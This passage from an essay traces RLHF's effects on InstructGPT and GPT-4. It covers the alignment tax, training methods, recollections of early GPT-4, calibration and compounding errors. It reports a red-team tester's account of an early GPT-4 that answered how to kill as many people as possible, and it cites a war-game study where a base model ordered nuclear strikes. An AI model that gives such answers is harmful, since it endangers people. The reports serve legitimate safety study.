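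InstructGPT also hedged too much on some questions. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging in general because they had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT could accept false premises too, and it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

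### The cost

The researchers measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 (0.1% of that) and PPO took 60 (1.6%). On customers' prompts, this training improved the answers more than making the model 100 times larger.

InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although about 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little involved code. This fits OpenAI's view that fine-tuning mostly unlocked existing abilities. But the new behavior did not always carry over completely. When someone asked for the frog story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English.

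### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made GPT-3 worse at some other tasks. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models that lacked such training. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
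|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column gives the results of the researchers' remedy, which was to keep practicing next-token prediction during PPO. For every answer the policy wrote, they also trained it on eight samples of GPT-3's original pretraining text. The policy then maximized

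expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model) + γ × average log p(pretraining text)

with γ, the weight on the pretraining text, set to 27.8. This doubled the training time but hardly changed how well labelers liked the answers. OpenAI used "InstructGPT" for the models trained this way.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for pretraining text. When the researchers raised the penalty coefficient β to 100 times its usual value in tests on the smallest model, the scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty is computed only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly measure changes in the model's other abilities, whereas pretraining text exercises many of them.

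Adding pretraining text to PPO training recovered only a little of the lost performance on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model scored 13.1, and the model trained with added pretraining text scored 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the decline.

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported a different pattern a few months later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of many sizes and compared their average scores on seven tests before and after RLHF. The small models scored much lower after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompts contained no worked examples, and about the same when the prompts included them. They called this an "alignment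 bonus", and warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion. They suggested that larger models learn more from fine-tuning and lose less of what they learned earlier.

Size cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. OpenAI's largest model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's, yet when trained without pretraining text, its scores fell more than those of the two smaller InstructGPT models on all four tests in the table. On SQuAD, for example, PPO lowered the largest model's score by about 18 points and the smallest's by about 11. The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement, since Anthropic's seven did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation. But both teams used HellaSwag, and Anthropic's largest model improved on it while OpenAI's got worse.

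The two procedures differed in several ways that might matter. Bai and colleagues did not fine-tune on labelers' demonstrations, and they collected new comparisons and updated their models about once a week. Their reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a reward model with 6 billion. Neither team tested these differences one at a time, so the two papers show only that a large model can go through RLHF without losing much performance, but does not always.

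### Which models used RLHF

The InstructGPT models OpenAI sold through its API were not the ones in the paper, though many people have assumed they were. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the API versions on the same human feedback using a "similar but slightly different" method. It explained the difference only late that year, when it published an index of its models for researchers.

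According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a supervised method it called FeedME. It fine-tuned them on human demonstrations and on answers from its own models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. FeedME uses these ratings only to select examples for the model to imitate. It uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, and the model learns nothing from poorly rated answers. The first OpenAI instruction model in the index to use PPO was text-davinci-003, released on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

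The mistake had spread widely by then. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects its author's earlier claim that RLHF caused text-davinci-002 to settle on the same few outputs. The author had discussed this claim with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had corrected the premise. When a commenter on the post asked Jan Leike which models had written the top-rated answers, he replied that they were a mix of previously trained ones. If some of those had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may still have acquired some effects of RLHF by imitation.

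The base model had also changed. The index showed that text-davinci-001 came from GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came from GPT-3.5, a newer series pretrained on a mix of text and code. Users who found text-davinci-002 much better than GPT-3 were therefore seeing the effects of a new base model and supervised fine-tuning, without PPO.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating the effect of PPO. OpenAI told customers that the new model wrote better, handled more complex instructions and was better at long-form text. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports some early measurements, though Scale had supplied human feedback for the model and so had an interest in the result. The new model had mainly become easier to use without examples. When asked to classify 250 Yelp reviews without any, it was more than 30% more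 accurate than text-davinci-002. With four examples in the prompt, it got 87.2% right and text-davinci-002 got 91.6%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance.

Its outputs were also about 65% longer for the same prompts, Scale found, and its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words instead of 23. The extra text was often useful, but Schulman had warned on Talk RL that people often prefer longer answers and that a careless developer ends up with a very verbose model. Some of the improvement customers saw in long-form writing may have been only an increase in length.

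OpenAI noted in the index that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so even this comparison is not a controlled experiment. RLHF alone does not explain GPT-3.5's quality, because a new base model and supervised training on highly rated answers came first, and ChatGPT later added dialogue data. The InstructGPT paper is better evidence for the value of the preference stage, since the SFT and PPO models in its 73% result both started from the same GPT-3 model.

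## What OpenAI's researchers saw in GPT-4 in August 2022

OpenAI already had its InstructGPT method when GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, and researchers soon began using it to fine-tune the new model. One person who used GPT-4 in the following months remembers it as a disappointment, while another remembers a technology that was obviously going to change the world. People were using several versions of the model at the time, and "early GPT-4" can mean the base model, one of the first fine-tuned versions, or something close to what OpenAI released in March 2023.

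### Tworek: long answers that lost coherence

The least flattering account comes from Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019 to work on robotics and later led the development of o1, its first reasoning model. He gave it on The MAD Podcast in October 2025, more than three years after the events, while explaining why reinforcement learning matters. According to Kowalski's summary, teams inside OpenAI were dissatisfied with GPT-4 shortly after its initial training because its longer responses lacked coherence, and RLHF eventually solved the problem.

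The word "underwhelming" appears in one of the episode's chapter titles, which podcast producers usually write, so it may not be Tworek's word. People also tell a stronger version of the story, in which the early model was very good at producing a single token but poor at anything long. Kowalski's summary includes only the part about long responses. The claim about single tokens depends less on memory, because OpenAI published some test scores from before and after RLHF.

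"Shortly after its initial training" most naturally refers to the base model. If so, some of the apparent incoherence may have been ordinary base-model behavior. A web page often moves from an article to a list of links and then to readers' comments, and a model that predicts web pages well will produce text that does the same. Someone hoping for a long answer would see the text leave the subject.

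### Brockman: a conversation without conversational training

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, remembers being impressed by GPT-4. On August 7, 2025, the day GPT-5 came out, he said on the daily technology talk show TBPN that GPT-4 had finished training on August 8, 2022. He said that after a first round of post-training, the model had many bugs but was "extremely creative".

OpenAI had fine-tuned this version on single requests, each paired with a suitable response. Brockman asked it a question and got an answer. When he asked a second question, the model used the whole exchange to reply, though it had not been fine-tuned to do this. He said this convinced him that chat would be the "killer application" for the model.

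If a user asks for a lasagna recipe and then writes "now make it vegetarian", the second message makes sense only in light of the first. A model that had only learned to match isolated requests with responses might ask what "it" was, or invent a new dish. Pretraining text includes many interviews, forum threads and scripts, so GPT-4 had probably learned how conversations work before fine-tuning. The single-turn examples would then have taught it to take the role of the person answering.

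The version Brockman used could have held a good conversation and still produced the kind of long responses that Tworek remembers. In a chat, the user adds a new message every few sentences, which can bring the model back to the subject if it has drifted. In a long answer, the model has only its own earlier text to follow.

It is also unclear from Brockman's description how much RLHF this version had received. A dataset of requests and proper responses sounds like SFT data. But the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 came out of OpenAI's work on instruction-following models, which John Schulman described to Patel as the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort. If Brockman's version had received only SFT, GPT-4 could hold a conversation without RLHF, and RLHF deserves less credit for making it usable.

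Brockman also told TBPN that OpenAI needed about a year and a half before its models' creative writing matched that of the buggy first version. That would be early 2024, almost a year after GPT-4's release. If he is right, the months of further training before the release made GPT-4 worse at creative writing, though he did not say why. One possible reason is that optimizing for a single reward makes a model more likely to give the answers that score best and less likely to give unusual ones.

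He was more emphatic a year later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying it was obvious from the first time anyone at OpenAI talked to GPT-4 that it would change the world. He remembered spending the week after training ended "just feeling the reality of it". As evidence, he said the model could give sensible answers to almost any question and got a 5, the top mark, in AP Biology, an exam that American high school students take for college credit. Much of that exam is multiple choice and the written answers are fairly short, so a model with the problem Tworek described could still do well on it.

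### Schulman: excitement and unhinged outputs

Schulman spoke to Patel in May 2024, less than two years after the events and more than a year before Tworek's and Brockman's interviews. He said that the first versions of GPT-4 fine-tuned to follow instructions were very good and that "everyone got really excited" on seeing them. They occasionally produced amazing outputs but were clearly unreliable. They sometimes made up a lot of facts or wrote things he called "pretty unhinged", and he did not consider them ready for release.

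Brockman also remembered both promise and faults, but he blamed the faults on bugs. Schulman did not mention bugs or single out long answers as the problem. If these versions had received the full InstructGPT training, as Schulman suggests, then a first pass of RLHF was not enough to make GPT-4 dependable, and the fix must have included more rounds of training, better data or both.

Schulman and Brockman also disagree about what the excitement led to. Schulman, who was running a separate project to build a chatbot on GPT-3.5, recalled that people "forgot about chat for a little while" after seeing GPT-4 follow instructions. Brockman recalled that chat's potential became clear during the same period. Both can be right if Brockman was thinking about chatting with GPT-4 while most of his colleagues lost interest in GPT-3.5. Brockman admitted to TBPN that he had been so focused on GPT-4 that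 he underestimated GPT-3.5.

### An outside tester

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent about two months in 2022 testing an early GPT-4 for OpenAI's red team, a group recruited to look for ways the model could cause harm. In the episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he said the model stood out for its raw power and for being "totally amoral". It did whatever the user asked without refusing or lecturing, and it answered even when testers asked how to kill as many people as possible.

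Judging by that answer, Labenz was probably using a version much like the ones Schulman described. GPT-3 tended to respond to a question like this by listing more questions. A model that consistently answers has almost certainly been fine-tuned to do so, and one that answers this question has had little training in what to refuse. InstructGPT's training method, which put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, would produce such a model.

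Labenz did not work for OpenAI, so his opinion of the model's power usefully supports that of the two OpenAI executives who were enthusiastic about it. But he was on the red team, and a tester looking for danger pays most attention to what a model can do at its worst or most capable, and less to whether its paragraphs follow from one another. In November 2023, 80,000 Hours recorded an interview in which he described his red-team work and his dealings with OpenAI's board in 2022. He thought these might help explain the upheaval at the company that month.

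### The base model in outsiders' hands

OpenAI has given a few outside researchers access to GPT-4's base model, and some have described it online. They found it far more capable than GPT-3.5's base model, at least when they generated several continuations and picked the best one before continuing. One of them was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any of the text, so readers had little way to check these impressions.

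Picking continuations by hand makes a large difference to long text. For example, if one in five of the model's paragraphs were good enough to keep, and each paragraph's quality were independent of the others, the model would write five good paragraphs in a row about 0.03% of the time. A person who generated ten candidates for each paragraph would have an 89% chance of finding at least one good one, and so a 57% chance of getting through all five. These figures are invented, but they show how someone who selects the output can be impressed by a model that disappoints people who use its first attempt.

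This is a form of best-of-n sampling with a person in place of the reward model. If picking the best samples was enough to get long, coherent text from the base model, then GPT-4 could already write such text, though not consistently, and RLHF would have had good outputs to reinforce.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The simplest way to reconcile "underwhelming" with "everyone got really excited" is to assume they describe different checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. On this reading, Tworek was talking about the base model, and Brockman, Schulman and Labenz about fine-tuned ones. Tworek's story supports this, since RLHF comes later in it, as the fix for the disappointing model. But Brockman remembers being amazed when he talked to GPT-4 within about a week of the end of training, which leaves only a few days for people to be disappointed with the base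 model. Some of them may have been looking at checkpoints from before training ended.

They may also have all been reacting to the same fine-tuned models. Schulman's description could support either verdict, because a researcher who remembered the best outputs would call the models amazing, while one who needed a good answer every time would be disappointed. People who had expected a lot from OpenAI's largest training run would have been easier to disappoint. Both explanations are probably partly true, and neither requires anyone to have misremembered.

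An anonymous rumor that spread in 2023 does not fit the other evidence. It claimed that the whole GPT-4 team had thought scaling was dead until Brockman disappeared for weeks and somehow made the model work. None of the named witnesses has said anything like this about scaling. Before the main run was over, OpenAI had also used much smaller models, trained in similar ways, to predict how GPT-4 would perform, and it checked those predictions against the final run. The rumor may have grown out of bugs that Brockman later said had broken the first post-trained version. But bugs in fine-tuning would not show whether a larger pretrained model was better.

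### How far to trust the recollections

Schulman and Brockman both say that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, which agrees with OpenAI's March 2023 system card. Impressions of the model are harder to check, because later models easily affect people's memories of how good an earlier one seemed. Brockman told Stratechery that this happens at OpenAI all the time. When a new model arrives, "all we see is just flaws in the previous one." By October 2025, Tworek had spent years working on models that could reason through long problems, and the first GPT-4 must have looked crude beside them.

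Each speaker also had a point to make. Tworek was explaining reinforcement learning, his own field, and in his story it rescues a disappointing model. Brockman was promoting GPT-5 in one interview and OpenAI's newest model, Astra, in the other, and describing each generation as a leap suits both purposes. Schulman's account is less flattering to his own project than it could have been, because he says his colleagues lost interest in the chatbot that became ChatGPT. Because his account is candid and earlier than the others, it is the best single source on the first fine-tuned versions.

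Most readers also know Tworek's account through summaries, which can change details. Brockman's transcript is public, so summaries of his account can be checked. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025) gives August 8 as the date of GPT-4's first round of post-training, but Brockman gave it as the date training ended. It also says GPT-3 was released in 2019, although Brockman said only that OpenAI had the model by then. These errors are small, but understanding what Tworek saw depends on a similar detail, whether the incoherent answers came from the base model or a fine-tuned one.

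OpenAI released few records from the time. When Fortune covered the launch in March 2023, the researchers who had built GPT-4 described their methods only in general terms. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the software company Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI's 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training data. The system card includes some answers from an early version fine-tuned to follow instructions, alongside answers from the launch version. These mainly show how the two versions handled dangerous requests, so they support Labenz's account more than Tworek's.

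### From August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing it, though Brockman has called the delay six months and OpenAI has also referred to eight months of safety work. According to the system card, OpenAI spent the time evaluating the model, testing it with hostile prompts, and improving both the model and its safeguards. Making long answers coherent can only have been part of this work, because the model also readily explained how to kill people and needed a good deal of other training before the public could use it.

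Schulman told Patel that his colleagues eventually combined the instruction-following data with the conversations collected for the chatbot, hoping to get the strengths of both. The chat models were easier to use and more accurate about what they could and could not do. OpenAI probably used this mixture to train the GPT-4 it released. If so, the released model differed from the August versions in its training data as well as its length of training.

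The people giving feedback may have changed too. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, said that GPT-4 had received much more RLHF, or something like it, than earlier models. He added, as hearsay, that many of the people judging its answers now had PhDs. Experts can catch mistakes in technical answers that InstructGPT's contractors might have missed, so they could have improved GPT-4's long answers even with the same training method. OpenAI has not confirmed that the judges changed.

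He also mentioned a difference unrelated to feedback, GPT-4's larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The standard window was 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, twice the size of the previous generation's. Users who switched from an older model to GPT-4 in March 2023 and found that it kept track of long conversations better were seeing the effects of a larger window and a stronger base model as well as RLHF.

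OpenAI had also worked on letting developers steer the model. At launch it introduced a "system" message that let developers set the model's style and task, in place of ChatGPT's fixed tone and length. It acknowledged that the model did not follow these messages perfectly, and that they were the easiest way to get around the model's limits.

Brockman was the witness most impressed by GPT-4 at first sight, but he too seems to agree with Tworek that pretraining alone did not make it useful. On Cheeky Pint, an interview show hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he called GPT-3 perhaps "the world's best demo machine" and said that making its applications reliable was very hard. He said companies could build real businesses on OpenAI's models only once they had GPT-4 and OpenAI had begun to work out how to do post-training well.

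OpenAI kept tuning GPT-4 after the release. Patel pointed out to Schulman that the May 2024 version had an Elo score about 100 points above the original's, which means that people would prefer its answer to the original's about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. The causes he listed included better data, more data, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new feedback.

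## GPT-4 before and after RLHF: single-token answers and long ones

OpenAI's published test scores mostly support the claim that GPT-4 was good at single-token answers before RLHF. Tworek's claim about long answers is harder to check because no one has published a comparison of GPT-4's long answers before and after RLHF. Much of the case for it is arithmetic, since errors too rare to matter in a one-token answer can ruin a thousand-token one.

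### Exam scores

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI ran the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice portions of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The base model did better on 15 of the exams and the RLHF model on 13. These are some of the results:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
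| Advanced Sommelier (theory) | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |

The biggest differences come from short exams. The 13-point drop in microeconomics amounts to four questions. The medical program is by far the longest test, so the base model's 3-point lead there is less likely to be due to chance. Nori and colleagues, who had access to the base model, reported a similar gap in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). The base model scored 3% to 5% higher than the released model across 14 sets of medical questions. OpenAI wrote at the launch that RLHF lowers exam scores unless developers work to prevent it.

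Each exam answer was a single letter, but the model first wrote an explanation of up to 512 tokens. The prompt opened with the words "ANSWER KEY" and five solved problems, each with an explanation of a little over a hundred words. If the base model had become incoherent within a paragraph, its scores should have suffered, so it probably could write a sound paragraph when the prompt showed it examples. The letter is only a rough test of this, though, because a model that already knows the answer can still choose correctly after a rambling explanation.

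MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, comes closer to a pure one-token test, because the model picks a letter without explaining first. The base model scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The base model also did well on tasks that required more writing. It solved 92.0% of the grade-school math problems in GSM-8K by writing out its reasoning, although OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's training problems in pretraining. It wrote working Python functions for 67.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with no worked examples in the prompt. One wrong line can make a function fail, so the base model could already write short sequences that had to be almost entirely correct.

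### Calibration

The base model's clearest advantage on single-token answers was its calibration. OpenAI took questions from MMLU, grouped the answer choices by the probability the model gave them, and checked how often the choices in each group were correct. The average gap between probability and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error, was 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) for the base model and 0.074 (7.4 points) after post-training.

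A simple example shows how training on rewards can cause this. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer. If the model picks A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

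This keeps rising until q reaches 1. The model then assigns A a probability of 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. A KL penalty keeps q below 1, but only slightly below if the penalty is weak.

However, the model's answers get better. A program that draws answers at random from the calibrated model's probabilities picks B 30% of the time and is right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With the overconfident model, it is right in 70%. Chatbots normally choose tokens this way, so the change that damaged GPT-4's calibration may have made its answers more dependable.

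*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later reported similar losses in other models, drawing on more than 650 evaluations. Base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were calibrated on the meaning of their answers, regardless of phrasing. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could having the model reason step by step before answering. The paper's theory is that a base model is calibrated when it can predict the spread of its possible answers before it starts to write. That is less likely when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, so good calibration on short answers doesn't necessarily extend to long ones.

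Developers can repair some of the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers used more supervised fine-tuning to restore the calibration of Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar repair to an overconfident version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on preference comparisons. But according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), standard training still harms calibration, partly because most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which means guessing never lowers a model's score.

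### TruthfulQA

RLHF also improved GPT-4's choice of short answers on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of popular misconceptions by Lin, Hilton and Evans. In OpenAI's version, the model only had to choose from a list of short answers. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model did much better. OpenAI's system card reports about 60% accuracy for the improved model and 30% for an earlier version.

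One question was "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?" After RLHF, GPT-4 answered that you can. People write the proverb that you can't far more often than they contradict it, so the proverb is a good prediction of what comes next in a text. A model can therefore predict the next token very well and still give a wrong one-sentence answer. The exams didn't show this difference between predicting text and answering correctly, because correct answers usually follow the words "ANSWER KEY".

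RLHF probably raised GPT-4's TruthfulQA score by making it choose true answers over familiar ones rather than by teaching it new facts, since its exam scores stayed flat. OpenAI also trained specifically for this, in part by having GPT-4 list the invented claims in a response, rewrite the response without them, and check the new version, repeating the process up to five times. It then paired each successful rewrite with the original as a comparison for training the reward model. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained any TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4 having seen them in training.

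### Open-ended requests and essays

OpenAI's main evidence on open-ended requests is a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or the API. Labelers preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of them. They saw one response from each model, unlabeled and in random order, and judged whether each was what the user would have wanted. OpenAI left out sensitive prompts, very common ones and short ones such as "Hello, ChatGPT!" Both models had gone through RLHF, so the result shows that GPT-4 was better at open-ended requests but not how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

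The exams also included essays and other written answers, but OpenAI reported those scores only for the RLHF model. GPT-4 earned 100% of the points on the written questions in AP Art History and 95% in AP US History, but only 53% in AP English Language and 39% in AP English Literature. On the two GRE essays it averaged 4 out of 6, the same as GPT-3.5. Each exam had few written questions, and OpenAI ran each question only once. Still, the high history scores suggest that length alone was not a serious problem for the released model, at least up to the length of an exam essay.

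OpenAI said the base model would be hard to compare fairly on these questions because the company's method of collecting written answers probably favored models that follow instructions. It also said the base model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions." A fair test would use prompts that make a long answer the natural continuation, then have people rate both models' coherence at several lengths. No one has published such a test for GPT-4.

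*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) is the nearest thing to a test of whether GPT-4 was less coherent over long answers before RLHF. It ran simulated war games with several models, including GPT-4 and its base model. The base model was "quite unpredictable" and chose the most severe actions much more often than the models trained with RLHF. It ordered an average of 2.48 nuclear strikes per nation, about one for every three messages it sent. But the study measured escalation, and the base model's lack of safety training could explain its choices even if its writing was coherent.

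### How small errors add up

Without a direct comparison, the best argument that the base model would struggle with long answers is about probability. Suppose that each token has a chance e of ruining the answer, and that these chances are independent. The probability that an answer of n tokens survives is

(1 − e)^n

| Fatal errors per token | 1 token | 100 tokens | 600 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
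| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 55% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% | 5% | 0.7% |

A model that gets 0.1% of tokens wrong and one that gets 0.5% wrong look almost identical on one-token answers. At 1,000 tokens, the first succeeds more than a third of the time and the second almost never does. A model could therefore do very well on short tests and still write poor essays. For the same reason, a small improvement per token, whatever its cause, can make long answers much better.

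GPT-4's math score gives a rough estimate of how often the base model made fatal errors. If a GSM-8K solution takes about 100 tokens, a success rate of 92.0% implies about 0.08% fatal errors per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have no fatal errors 43% of the time. This estimate could easily be wrong, because a model may fail by misunderstanding a problem from the start, and pretraining on similar problems probably raised the score. Mistakes that would spoil a calculation also do less harm in an essay.

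### Exposure bias

The formula assumes a constant error rate throughout an answer, but a language model may become less reliable as it writes, because in pretraining it practiced continuing other people's text rather than text containing its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In RLHF, by contrast, the model learns from answers it wrote itself.

Suppose a model is writing commentary on a chess game and wrongly reports that White has lost the queen. This mistake is rare in chess books, so the model's training data contains few examples of how to continue from it. The easiest continuation is to treat the queen as gone, and the commentary then matches the actual game less with every move.

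Following one mistake with more can even be good prediction, because a text that contains one blunder probably has a careless author, who is likely to make others. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's pretraining data included both weak and strong reasoning, and both self-contradictory and consistent statements. A model trained to predict all of this has learned to continue bad text with more bad text.

Repetition is the best-known example of a model's own output making its later output worse. Holtzman and colleagues studied it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). Searching for the most probable continuation produced text that was bland or incoherent, or that kept repeating the same phrase. Each repetition made the model more likely to repeat the phrase again. Drawing tokens at random avoids most loops but sometimes picks unsuitable tokens, because a model spreads a little probability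 over thousands of them. If those tokens together have a 0.5% chance at each position, a 600-token answer will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Exposure bias only partly explains the loops. As Holtzman and colleagues pointed out, people do not write by always choosing the most probable word, so searching for the most probable text produces something unnatural even with a good model.

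### LeCun's argument and its critics

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the survival formula in 2023 to argue against all autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he defined e as the chance that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. Training can make e smaller, he wrote, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He later repeated the argument in a seminar at New York University, where, according to PPC Land, he said that these models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

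Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether errors really are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

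Recovery changes the result completely. Suppose a model goes off track with probability e at each token and, once off track, returns with probability r. In a long answer, the share of tokens that are on track settles at

r / (r + e)

With illustrative values of 0.5% for e and 5% for r, this is 91% however long the answer gets, and each digression lasts 20 tokens on average. A reader may forgive a few digressions in a travel guide, but a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. LeCun's formula is therefore a better fit for tasks where every step must be right than for ordinary prose.

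Errors that cluster in certain answers also ruin fewer answers than independent ones. Suppose half of a model's answers have no risk of fatal error and the other half have a risk of 0.2% per token. The average risk is still 0.1%, but 57% of 1,000-token answers avoid a fatal error, compared with 37% if every token in every answer had that same 0.1% risk.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov et al., 2025) proposes instead that errors occur mainly at a few "key tokens", about 5% to 10% of the total, where the text could go in several directions, while the rest are easy to predict. This alone does not make long answers reliable. If 50 of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key tokens and each has a 2% chance of a fatal error, the answer has a 36% chance of avoiding one, almost the same as with a 0.1% risk at every token. The argument works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly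 than the answer does, or if the model gets better at handling them. In the more general treatment in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), the rate at which reliability falls also depends on how tokens are correlated.

### Measurements on long tasks

Correlated errors can also make matters worse. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of models on repetitive tasks with one correct answer per step. Success dropped sharply after a certain length, usually between 10 and 300 steps, whereas with independent errors the logarithm of the success rate would have fallen in a straight line as the task got longer. The models could take in about 100,000 tokens or more, so they had not run out of room. The researchers fitted the results with a model like those physicists use for magnets, in which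 an error at one position affects the chance of error at every other. They based it on the way attention connects each token to earlier ones, but did not derive it from that mechanism.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a related explanation, in which small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. The paper's formula has only two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on many tasks, with some exceptions. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that failure on a long repetitive task need not mean that a model's reasoning has collapsed.

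*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested how well models carry out long tasks and argued that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. But models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the context, as exposure bias would predict. This effect was weaker in models that reasoned before answering.

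All these experiments used models newer than GPT-4 and tasks with definite answers. They show that compounding error is real, but they cannot show how much of it occurred in the prose that disappointed OpenAI's researchers in 2022.

They also give little support to LeCun's conclusion that such models are doomed. In a debate with him reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed out that language models can solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Those solutions require long chains of correct steps. LeCun is right that training may never eliminate errors, but long answers can still be reliable if errors are rare enough. With one fatal error per 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would have a 99% chance of containing none.

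## Why a reward for the whole answer can improve long text

Long answers become reliable when serious errors are rare enough, or when one error stops leading to others. RLHF could help with both because, unlike next-token training, it uses human judgments of finished answers, trains the model on its own text, and lets labelers reward answers better than any they could write. It also moves probability toward good answers instead of spreading it over everything people write. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these effects in GPT-4, so the evidence comes from theory, smaller models and its researchers' statements.

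### Judging the finished answer

A 600-token travel guide might say in its first paragraph that a museum closes on Mondays, then in its fourth suggest visiting on Monday. The mistake may be a single token. Pretraining data might include a correct version of the guide, with "Tuesday" in the fourth paragraph. If the model learns to connect the two paragraphs and raises the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.3 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 1.1. At an average loss of 2 per token, the loss for the whole guide is 1,200, so this is an improvement of less than 0.1%, which the model could also get by predicting commas slightly better.

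A labeler comparing two guides might reject one because of that contradiction alone. If the guides are otherwise identical and 88% of labelers prefer the consistent one, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its reward 2 points higher.

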